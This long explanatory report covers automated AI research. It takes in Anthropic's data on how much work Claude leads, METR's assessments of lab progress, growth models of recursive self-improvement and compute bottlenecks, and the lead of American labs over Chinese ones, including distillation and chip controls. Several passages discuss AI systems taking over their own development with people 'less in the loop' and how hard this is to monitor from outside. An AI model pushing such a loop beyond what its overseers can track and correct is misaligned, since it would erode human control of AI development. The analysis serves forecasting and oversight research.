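In Anthropic's example of AL4, a data-processing job fails overnight, and an engineer gives Claude the error report and asks it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the job and describes what it did. The engineer checks the work and makes the final decision. Somebody still had to decide that the job should exist, so people could be choosing nearly all the directions even if a high share of work is at AL4.

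The share at AL4 rose very quickly from under 1 percent in February. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and could almost fully automate it by the end of that year. The forecast depends on the remaining work being much like the work Claude has already taken over. Repairs and other tasks with a clear end point were probably the easiest to hand over, so the rise may slow.

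### OpenAI, Google and Chinese labs

The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that the company defines the intern as a system that handles clearly specified research jobs assigned by people, some of which would take an experienced person days. According to 吕, the intern is weakest at deciding what to do, and people often have to step in on tasks longer than four hours. The intern is thus roughly comparable to Claude at AL3 or AL4, though OpenAI did not use that scale.

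Google's best-documented example is AlphaEvolve, which has moved from software to hardware, proposing a circuit design that Google included in its next generation of AI chips. At the Chinese lab Zhipu, an agent running its GLM-5.3 model did most of the work in a two-week project to adapt a related model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to Chinese-made chips. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, said full recursive self-improvement was still far off but that a loop in which models improve the systems that run them had begun. Elon Musk said in March that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving xAI's Grok models.

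These separate examples of AI improving code, chips and infrastructure show that several labs have automated some of the same kinds of engineering, but not which lab has automated the most. Adapting a model to new chips also suits agents unusually well, because the lab can immediately check whether the model still runs correctly and how fast it runs.

### Why more code need not mean faster progress

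A lab can write much more code without building better models any faster. Some of the extra code at Anthropic does work that people would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of software error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Such fixes are useful, but they may do little to speed up the development of better models.

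Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in the code its typical engineer merges almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to estimate research speed from that output, though some colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If each project needs a fixed amount of code and coding used to take half of researchers' time, then making coding instant would at most double the number of projects they finish and the amount of code they write. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that other work has also sped up, or that projects now use far more code. For example, a team might test many more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

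Researchers' own estimates don't settle the matter either, and there are good reasons to distrust them. In March, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a trial in early 2025 in which developers felt that AI had made them faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but people may still be just as bad at estimating how much time they save. METR (2026) also criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and judged that it gave little evidence about overall risk.

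Even an accurate measure of productivity would not directly measure progress, because more productive researchers still have to wait for experiments and share limited compute. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a blog post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates a much lower requirement, with researchers doing their work about five times as fast. The post argues that Mythos probably did not make staff four times as productive, because that would already imply very fast progress.

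METR's assessment of Anthropic in October tried to measure progress more directly, by how fast the company's models improved on well-specified tasks. It found that they were improving roughly twice as fast as before. According to a summary by Globaia, METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speed-up, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. This fits Redwood's conversion better than Anthropic's, unless the effect of AI on staff had grown about tenfold since the spring. The summary also says that most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers. AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

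If these findings are right, AI can double the pace of a lab's research while people still direct most of it. Whether such gains compound depends on more than the share of work that AI does.

### What outsiders cannot measure

Outsiders can test only the models that labs release. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change of pace. An outside analyst could therefore reasonably have concluded that progress was not accelerating. Adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times and made a single jump harder to believe.

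METR had access to much more, including training metrics, scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. But Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from the published report, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible in a race, but the cuts mean readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also unsure what to make of it.

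It can be unclear whether a lab has crossed a warning threshold it set for itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The 26 percent figure is also hard to check because, as Anthropic admits, the boundary between AI collaborating and AI leading is partly subjective. Two labs with identical workflows could honestly report quite different shares. Anthropic says comparisons between labs would need a common method and outside verification. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access to data similar to what its own risk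 teams have.

*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic also publishes how it divides its compute, which the company considers one of the easiest inputs to verify. An inspector could use such records to confirm how much computing went into a set of experiments, but could not learn from them whether a person or Claude had thought of the experiments, or how long the work would have taken without AI.

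## Whether automated research would keep speeding up

AI may already have helped to double the pace of research at Anthropic, but that could be a one-off gain. For the pace to keep rising, each improvement must speed up research by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding the next one. Economists have a standard model for comparing these effects. Estimates from past data fall on both sides of the threshold for continued acceleration, and the biggest open question is how much automated researchers could achieve without more compute.

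### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. For AI, its main quantity is software efficiency, A. If A doubles, a lab needs half as much compute to reach the same performance. With L for research labour, the model is

growth rate of A = δ L^λ / A^β

The constant δ stands for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times as many researchers to double its pace. The exponent β expresses how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is also 0.5, then once A has quadrupled, the same team improves it at half the percentage rate. A lab staffed by people therefore has to keep hiring just to maintain its pace. Computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all followed this pattern, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What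 if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

Automation changes where the labour comes from. If AI does all the research, L is the number of AI researchers a lab can run. That number is proportional to the lab's compute C multiplied by A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many copies on the same chips. Replacing L with C × A and holding compute fixed gives

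growth rate of A = k A^(λ − β)

where k is a constant. Call the exponent p, so that p = λ − β. If p is positive, every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If p is zero, efficiency keeps growing at the same percentage rate, and if p is negative, growth slows down.

Many papers state the same condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and progress accelerates if r is above 1. The Oxford researcher Toby Ord instead defines r as 1 + λ − β in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The threshold is 1 under both definitions, but with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5 by the usual definition and 1.2 by Ord's. From here on, r means λ/β.

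Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" because the model describes a growing workforce rather than growing intelligence. Ord treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. Chan and colleagues make the related point that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

### An example with fixed compute

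Suppose efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over the research, and the lab gets no more chips. The starting growth rate g₀ is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10 a year. In the model, 1/g falls by p every year, where g is the current growth rate. For the pace to rise tenfold, 1/g has to drop from 1/g₀ to a tenth of that, which takes

0.9 / (p × g₀) years

| p | Time until the pace is ten times as fast | Gain in efficiency by then | Time until the model predicts infinite growth |
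|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.1 years | 100,000-fold | 4.6 years |
| 0.4 | 2.0 years | 316-fold | 2.3 years |

r alone does not determine these times. Exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 give an r of 1.5 and a p of 0.2. Exponents of 0.3 and 0.2 give the same r but a p of only 0.1, and reaching a tenfold pace would then take about eight years.

Nobody knows whether software has room for such gains. The research group Forethought assumes in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that efficiency could improve by a factor of a million to 10¹⁶ after full automation before it reaches its limits. Both examples would fit within that assumed range, but the process depends much more on the assumption when p is small.

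If p were −0.4, the pace would halve after 2.3 years and fall to a third of its initial level after 4.6. Efficiency would still improve about 68-fold in ten years, compared with 59,000-fold if it kept tripling every year.

Even if p is negative, progress could be very fast for a while, because handing research over to AI could itself raise the pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could do the work of 2 million to 200 million researchers if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. Suppose this made progress ten times as fast overnight, and p were −0.4. The first three months would bring about 20 months' worth of progress. The pace would fall back to its old level in about two years, but by then efficiency would have improved 316-fold, which would otherwise have taken more than five years. Many people would call this an intelligence explosion, even though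 research would have been slowing down since the handover.

### Estimates of the returns to research

When efficiency grows at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates are hard to measure.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. It used the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort and took the rate of software progress from earlier studies. The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 percent interval for language models was about 1.1 to 3.2. The other two, roughly 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, included values well below the threshold.

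In September 2026, Chan and colleagues used these figures to estimate how quickly progress might accelerate. The 22 authors include AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Averaging across the three fields gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so p was 0.39. They assumed that efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, which is more than sixfold a year. Each later doubling would take 76 percent as long as the one before, and after about 17 months the pace would be ten times as fast. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If efficiency initially only tripled each year, the same p would give a tenfold pace after about 25 months.

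The λ of 1.40 is a reason for caution because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Duplicated effort would normally make the pace less than double. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable than either exponent. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the 17 months would become roughly two years.

Paper counts are also a poor measure of effort. The transformer's "residual connections", which carry each layer's input past the layer, draw heavily on computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out. Such a count also misses much of the labs' unpublished work. A broader measure that included academia would probably show effort growing more slowly, which would raise r. But labs were rapidly adding compute during the same years, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to researchers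 may have come from the extra chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make r look too high.

Ho and Whitfill's second method used OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers from 2022 to 2025, which grew about 3.7-fold and 2.3-fold a year, respectively. They gave compute two thirds of the weight and found that total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew threefold a year, so their estimate of r is just below 1.

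The answer depends heavily on how fast efficiency has grown, and published estimates disagree. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of threefold a year for pretraining, and of 3.5-fold and tenfold for all software improvements combined. If research effort triples each year, these imply r values of 1, 1.1 and 2.1. Another study it lists found that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, which would put r at 0.8 and 0.4 respectively. These figures are consistent both with research that keeps speeding up and with research that soon slows down.

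### Whether more researchers can make up for limited compute

Even a reliable estimate of r would not settle whether automated research would keep speeding up, because past progress came from researchers and compute growing together. An AI workforce could grow much faster than a lab's stock of chips, and researchers without enough chips to test their ideas may achieve little.

Ho and Whitfill estimated the effect with a simple formula in which research effort is K^(2/3) × L^(1/3), where K is the compute for experiments and L is labour. If compute is fixed, eight times as much labour only doubles research effort. They based the exponents on OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, and on adjustments that raised compute's share. With compute fixed, the labour exponent of 1/3 divides r by three, so the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become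 about 0.4 to 0.6. The exponents Chan and colleagues used would give a p of about −0.5, and the pace would fall instead of rising tenfold.

That formula assumes a particular ease of replacing compute with labour. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which labs increase compute per researcher when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and careful thinking can largely replace experiments. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either eventually holds everything up. With γ for the weight of compute and the supply of chips fixed, the conditions for explosive growth are:

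| Elasticity σ | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ) λ > β |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so ideas get easier to find over time |

Whitfill and Wu think the last condition is implausible, because it would let a fixed number of human researchers produce an explosion without any AI.

They collected data on wages, staff, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 yearly observations. They estimated σ at 2.58 when they treated compute as the input, which implies that labour could easily replace compute. The estimate fell to −0.10 when they instead used experiments near the size of the lab's largest training run. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

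The same history can support both answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose wages stay the same while compute becomes ten times cheaper, labs give each researcher 100 times as much of it, and the largest training runs become 100 times bigger. Compute per researcher has risen a hundredfold in response to a tenfold fall in its price relative to wages, which implies a σ of 2. But an experiment at full scale now costs ten times as much, because it takes 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price. Each researcher still gets as many of these experiments as before despite the higher price, which implies a σ of zero.

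The second result follows partly from an assumption in the data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every lab in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they acknowledge that their estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which final training runs took only 10 percent of research and development compute and experiments took the rest.

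The choice between the two versions depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. If tests at a thousandth of full scale are good enough, a lab can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, this fixed advantage does not change the conditions for an explosion. To change them, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large runs from small ones. More efficient software does not automatically help either, because it increases the effective compute for experiments and for the largest models by the same factor.

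Researchers can predict some results from very small runs, but other improvements work only at scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing until the lab gets more compute. Automated researchers might then discover many good algorithms that their lab cannot yet use.

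Compute could limit progress and still leave room for a large speed-up. The example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* corresponds to a σ of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then make software progress about 30 times as fast, so a year's progress would take 12 days. If compute and labour have equal weight and λ is 1, the maximum speed-up is a factor of 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). This is 2 when σ is 0.5 and 1, meaning no speed-up, when σ is 0.

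*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, March 2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast, providing 900 times as much labour. The main finding was that compute for experiments would probably be a bottleneck. Five interviews cannot establish the value of σ, but they suggest that 900 times the labour would bring far less than 900 times the progress.

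In practice compute will not stay fixed, because better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller version of their model, where it can sustain an acceleration that software improvements alone could not. The loop is slower than software improvement, though, because chip factories and data centres take years to build.

### Data, slow tasks and long training runs

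Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028, text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace. Labs have partly replaced internet text with synthetic data and problems whose answers a program can check. These substitutes work well for AI research, but biology may depend on slower and more expensive experiments.

The loop only needs AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones improve at an ordinary pace. Dwarkesh Patel, however, expects better learning algorithms to help in every field, which would speed up broad capabilities too.

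Tasks that AI cannot do may also turn an acceleration into what Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts total compute to 55 percent of the original amount, and even making it infinitely efficient would still leave half. This is Amdahl's law applied to compute. Some improvements also have a low limit. If a program uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double the program's speed by using the chip more fully.

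Progress would then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work in which automation overcomes such bottlenecks if it spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

Dividing up the work is a further problem. In Jones's model, infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, but in reality some discoveries have to come before others and experiments take time. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, by Phil Trammell, adds a parameter for how much research can go on in parallel. Millions of virtual researchers could achieve surprisingly little if their lab could not divide up the work and combine the results.

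Long training runs are an especially difficult source of delay, since the largest can take three months or more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, efficiency is doubling every two weeks by the ninth doubling. If each new model still took three months to train, it would have to be about 64 times as efficient as the last to keep up that pace, and researchers would have to find all those improvements without help from the models in between. A lab can avoid some of the wait by training an existing model further or finding ways to train new ones faster, but nobody knows how far either approach can go.

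### Ord's result on the length of each cycle

Jones's model treats improvement as continuous, so every small gain immediately helps to produce the next. In reality, a lab has to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time" and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite in a finite time.

For that to happen, AI would have to complete infinitely many cycles before some date. If the first cycle takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the durations of 2, 1, ½, ¼ and so on add up to four years, so infinitely many cycles fit into that time. Capability would then grow without limit even if each cycle added the same fixed amount. But if no cycle can take less than a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and a finite number of finite gains adds up to a finite total, even if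 every gain is vastly larger than the last.

By Ord's theorem, growth becomes infinite at a finite date only if the durations of the cycles have a finite sum and the gains in capability do not. Cycles that keep getting shorter fail the first condition if they shrink too slowly. Durations of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, so infinitely many of these cycles cannot fit into a finite time.

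The theorem corrects the end of the continuous model's prediction. In the example with p = 0.4, that model has the pace becoming ten times as fast after two years and then infinite within another three months, about as long as a single large training run takes today. Ord thinks generation times probably have a lower limit, and expects the growth rate to climb as cycles get shorter and then settle at some high level. Progress would then continue at a fast exponential rate until it approached a ceiling on capability.

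This rules out very little that matters to the labs, since capability could still rise by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. Ord also notes that a tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even if the pace never rose again.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* derives a similar limit from a different model. It defines a reproduction number, which is above 1 if a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. With a reproduction number of 2 and a cycle of three months, the effect of an improvement at most doubles every three months, however much research the lab does. The number also falls as ideas become harder to find, so even strong acceleration can end.

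### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would have to help for the acceleration to sustain itself without more staff or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. With r set to 1, the condition was

6.5 × (gain in research productivity per index point) > 1

The 6.5 reflects how much the index has risen with training compute. The threshold is therefore a gain in research productivity of about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold, switching to it would have needed to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

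Their rough estimate of the actual gain was about 9 percent per point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, scored 16 points less than Opus 4.8, and studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. The estimate spreads the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 over those 16 points, and the true gain was probably lower.

The comparison averages over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest models may add more per point than the average. The threshold also depends on r. It would drop to 11 percent if r were 1.4 and rise to 31 percent if r were 0.5. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) calls the effect of better models on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link and does not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues judge that the gains have not yet reached the threshold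 but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

The doubled pace at Anthropic does not show whether automated research would keep speeding up, because a self-reinforcing loop may look like ordinary progress for some time after it begins.

### Measurements that would settle the matter

Only the labs can make the most useful measurements. Cunningham and colleagues propose several, as do Ho and Whitfill, and Ord adds the time each round of self-improvement takes.

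| What to find out | What a lab could measure | What would point to continued acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | Growth in efficiency, staff, compute for experiments and compute for AI researchers | Efficiency growing faster than total research effort |
| Whether labour can replace compute | Progress by teams with randomly assigned amounts of each | Large gains from extra AI labour with the same compute |
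| Whether small experiments are enough | How often results from small runs hold at full scale | Accurate predictions from ever smaller runs |
| How much better models help | Research output with an older and a newer model | Gains per index point that stay above the threshold |
| How long each cycle takes | Time from finding an improvement to using it in research | Cycles that keep getting shorter |

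Spending records would be the easiest place to start. Labs have disclosed almost nothing about how much they spend on running AI researchers, although OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has grown much faster than outsiders assume, the same progress implies a lower r.

The most informative test would give some teams more AI labour and others more compute, then compare what they achieve. It would be expensive, because only experiments near full scale can show whether the improvements carry over to the best models. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute and with both. Their answers would at least show whether they think a lack of compute holds them back more than a lack of researchers, though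 people often misjudge how much AI helps them.

Some popular measures are poor guides to whether automated research would keep speeding up. A model's time horizon could grow without limit once the model became perfectly reliable at one kind of task, even if it still learned slowly or lacked original ideas. Efficiency figures that cover only pretraining leave out improvements in later training and in the cost of running a model, which determines how many automated researchers a lab can afford.

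Ord shows that even good measurements over a limited range cannot prove whether growth will become infinite, because returns can rise or fall later. Near the threshold, small errors also lead to opposite forecasts. Better records could tell an r of 0.5 from an r of 2, but probably not 0.95 from 1.05.

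## Whether the first lab would keep its lead

Even if automated research keeps speeding up, the first lab to achieve it could lose its lead, because its rivals' research is speeding up too. Whether it stays ahead depends on how its growth compares with theirs and how easily they can copy its discoveries.

### Months ahead and capability ahead

When progress accelerates, a lab that stays a fixed number of months ahead has a growing lead in capability. Suppose two labs have equal compute and follow the same accelerating path, with one three months behind the other. Suppose also that efficiency initially triples every year and that p, the exponent that sets the acceleration, is 0.4.

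Suppose two labs have equal compute and follow the same accelerating path, but one is three months behind. Efficiency initially triples every year, and p, the exponent that sets the acceleration, is 0.4.

| Time since the leader's research began to accelerate | Leader's pace | Follower's pace | Leader's advantage in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1× | 0.9× | 1.3-fold |
| 1 year | 1.8× | 1.5× | 1.6-fold |
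| 18 months | 2.9× | 2.2× | 2.0-fold |
| About 2 years | 10× | 4.8× | 6.4-fold |

The follower is three months behind in every row. By the last row, the leader's efficiency doubles every 23 days, so the same three-month lag means a much larger gap in efficiency than it did at the start.

The leader's advantage might not last. If software then reached some limit, the follower would reach it three months later and the gap would close. A leader on the accelerating path may therefore have only a short time to turn its advantage into something more permanent. If p were −0.4, research would slow down instead, and the leader's advantage would shrink to 1.1-fold by the time the pace had fallen to a third.

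Real labs don't have equal compute. If progress is proportional to the amount of AI labour and two labs start level, a lab with 20 percent more compute is four months ahead by the time its pace has risen tenfold. If it instead starts three months behind, it overtakes the leader after 18 months. In this model, researchers who are 20 percent more productive have the same effect as 20 percent more compute, so a small difference in either can outweigh a short head start.

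Leaks of the leader's ideas help the follower, but they must speed up as the leader does to keep the gap from growing. At the start, leaks that would on their own halve the gap (measured in doublings of efficiency) every 20 months could hold it steady. Once the leader's pace has risen tenfold, they would need to be fast enough to halve it every 2.7 months. A single theft of all the leader's methods would close the gap at once, whatever its size.

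### How far behind China is

Measurements of the gap between American and Chinese AI seem to contradict each other. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the gap "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model 2.7 percent ahead in March, according to Business Today (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. But Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

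Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI notes that this gap is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That is a large difference in ability, even though 8 points is only about 5 percent of the leading models' scores, which are a little over 150.

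Converting points into months is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimates the same 8-point gap at four months, but the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points takes about seven months. Both figures could be right if the frontier rose unusually fast in 2026 or moved in jumps.

Seven months is much longer than the gap between the top American labs, which the AI Futures Project found to be up to two months. An argument that works for the lead over China may therefore fail for one American lab's lead over another.

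### Three ways to catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether labs with a tenth of the compute of frontier labs can compete by using it more efficiently. Anthropic, for example, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A technique that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap in place, so catching up requires techniques that help the follower more than the leader.

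A trailing lab can innovate faster than the leader. Having less compute pushes it to look for savings, and its cheaper training runs let it try riskier ideas. DeepSeek has produced several respected methods this way. But testing ideas takes compute, and some improvements, including the transformer, bring larger gains at larger scale. The richest labs can also pay more for talent. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI therefore expects most software innovations to come from labs with plenty of compute, as modern LLMs and reasoning models did.

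The follower can also copy methods by hiring the leader's staff, listening to gossip or reconstructing an idea from public hints. Merely knowing that something is possible helps. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several labs followed within months, some with a fraction of the training compute. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But even a lab that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep making progress during that time. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their models.

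The follower's clearest advantage is distillation, which means training on a rival's outputs. The leader has to work out how to solve a hard problem, and the follower can then train its own model on the solution. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold. If it reduced the follower's needs by a factor of four, a tenfold gap in compute would be equivalent to a 2.5-fold gap.

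Distillation does not require much data. About 4 billion tokens can be enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. But a small model cannot learn everything from a larger one this way. On a competition mathematics test, R1 scored 79.8 percent. A model distilled from it, with roughly as many parameters as R1 uses for each token, scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9 percent. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than on other work. To reason well in many settings, a model usually needs reinforcement learning from its own attempts, so the follower still has to build that training itself.

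A follower can pass the leader only through its own innovations. Copying and distillation narrow the gap, so the follower can overtake more easily if it later has a better idea or more compute.

### Distillation by Chinese labs

In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters then reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industry (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Developers can reuse such answers to train many models without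 querying OpenAI again.

People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Analysts cited by Osmonbekov (2026) in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* also thought it was not the only explanation. The documents Reuters reviewed show that distillation is common, but not how good Chinese models would be without it. Prominent American developers now borrow from Chinese labs too, by building products on their open models, as Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

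If distillation matters a great deal, the follower's pace depends on the leader's. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can build with its own chips, talent and data from what it gets from the United States, such as smuggled chips, stolen secrets and the outputs of American models. They argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down. In that case, a follower that mostly copies would soon have little left to copy, while one with strong research of its own could keep going and pass the leader. The seven-month lag is compatible with both kinds of follower.

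The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

### The gap in chips

Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two to three years, because China has trouble buying and making advanced chips. Smuggling chips and renting them abroad help China, but both are hard to measure, and a change in policy can cut them off.

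Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). Epoch AI projects that the Huawei site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

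Huawei's biggest constraint now is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much of this memory, according to Epoch AI, and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, implying that it produces about 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11-fold, but Nvidia's advantage per gigabyte should grow to ninefold, so Nvidia would still produce about 100 times as much computing power. Chinese chips also have less reliable software, so Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

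These figures compare two chipmakers, not the total computing power available to each country's labs. Exports could change that total quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

The US tightened its controls on 19 November, when it began requiring a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). Chinese labs had used overseas data centres to work with Nvidia chips they could not import. The Business Times reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) that Moonshot,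 a leading Chinese lab, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. Together, chip controls and action against distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind, according to Ahmed in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

A nine-month lead is still within the range of the past three years, though during an intelligence explosion it could mean an enormous gap in capability. Epoch AI notes that labs with more compute can run more AI researchers, which could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of compute stayed the same.

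### Using the leader's own model against it

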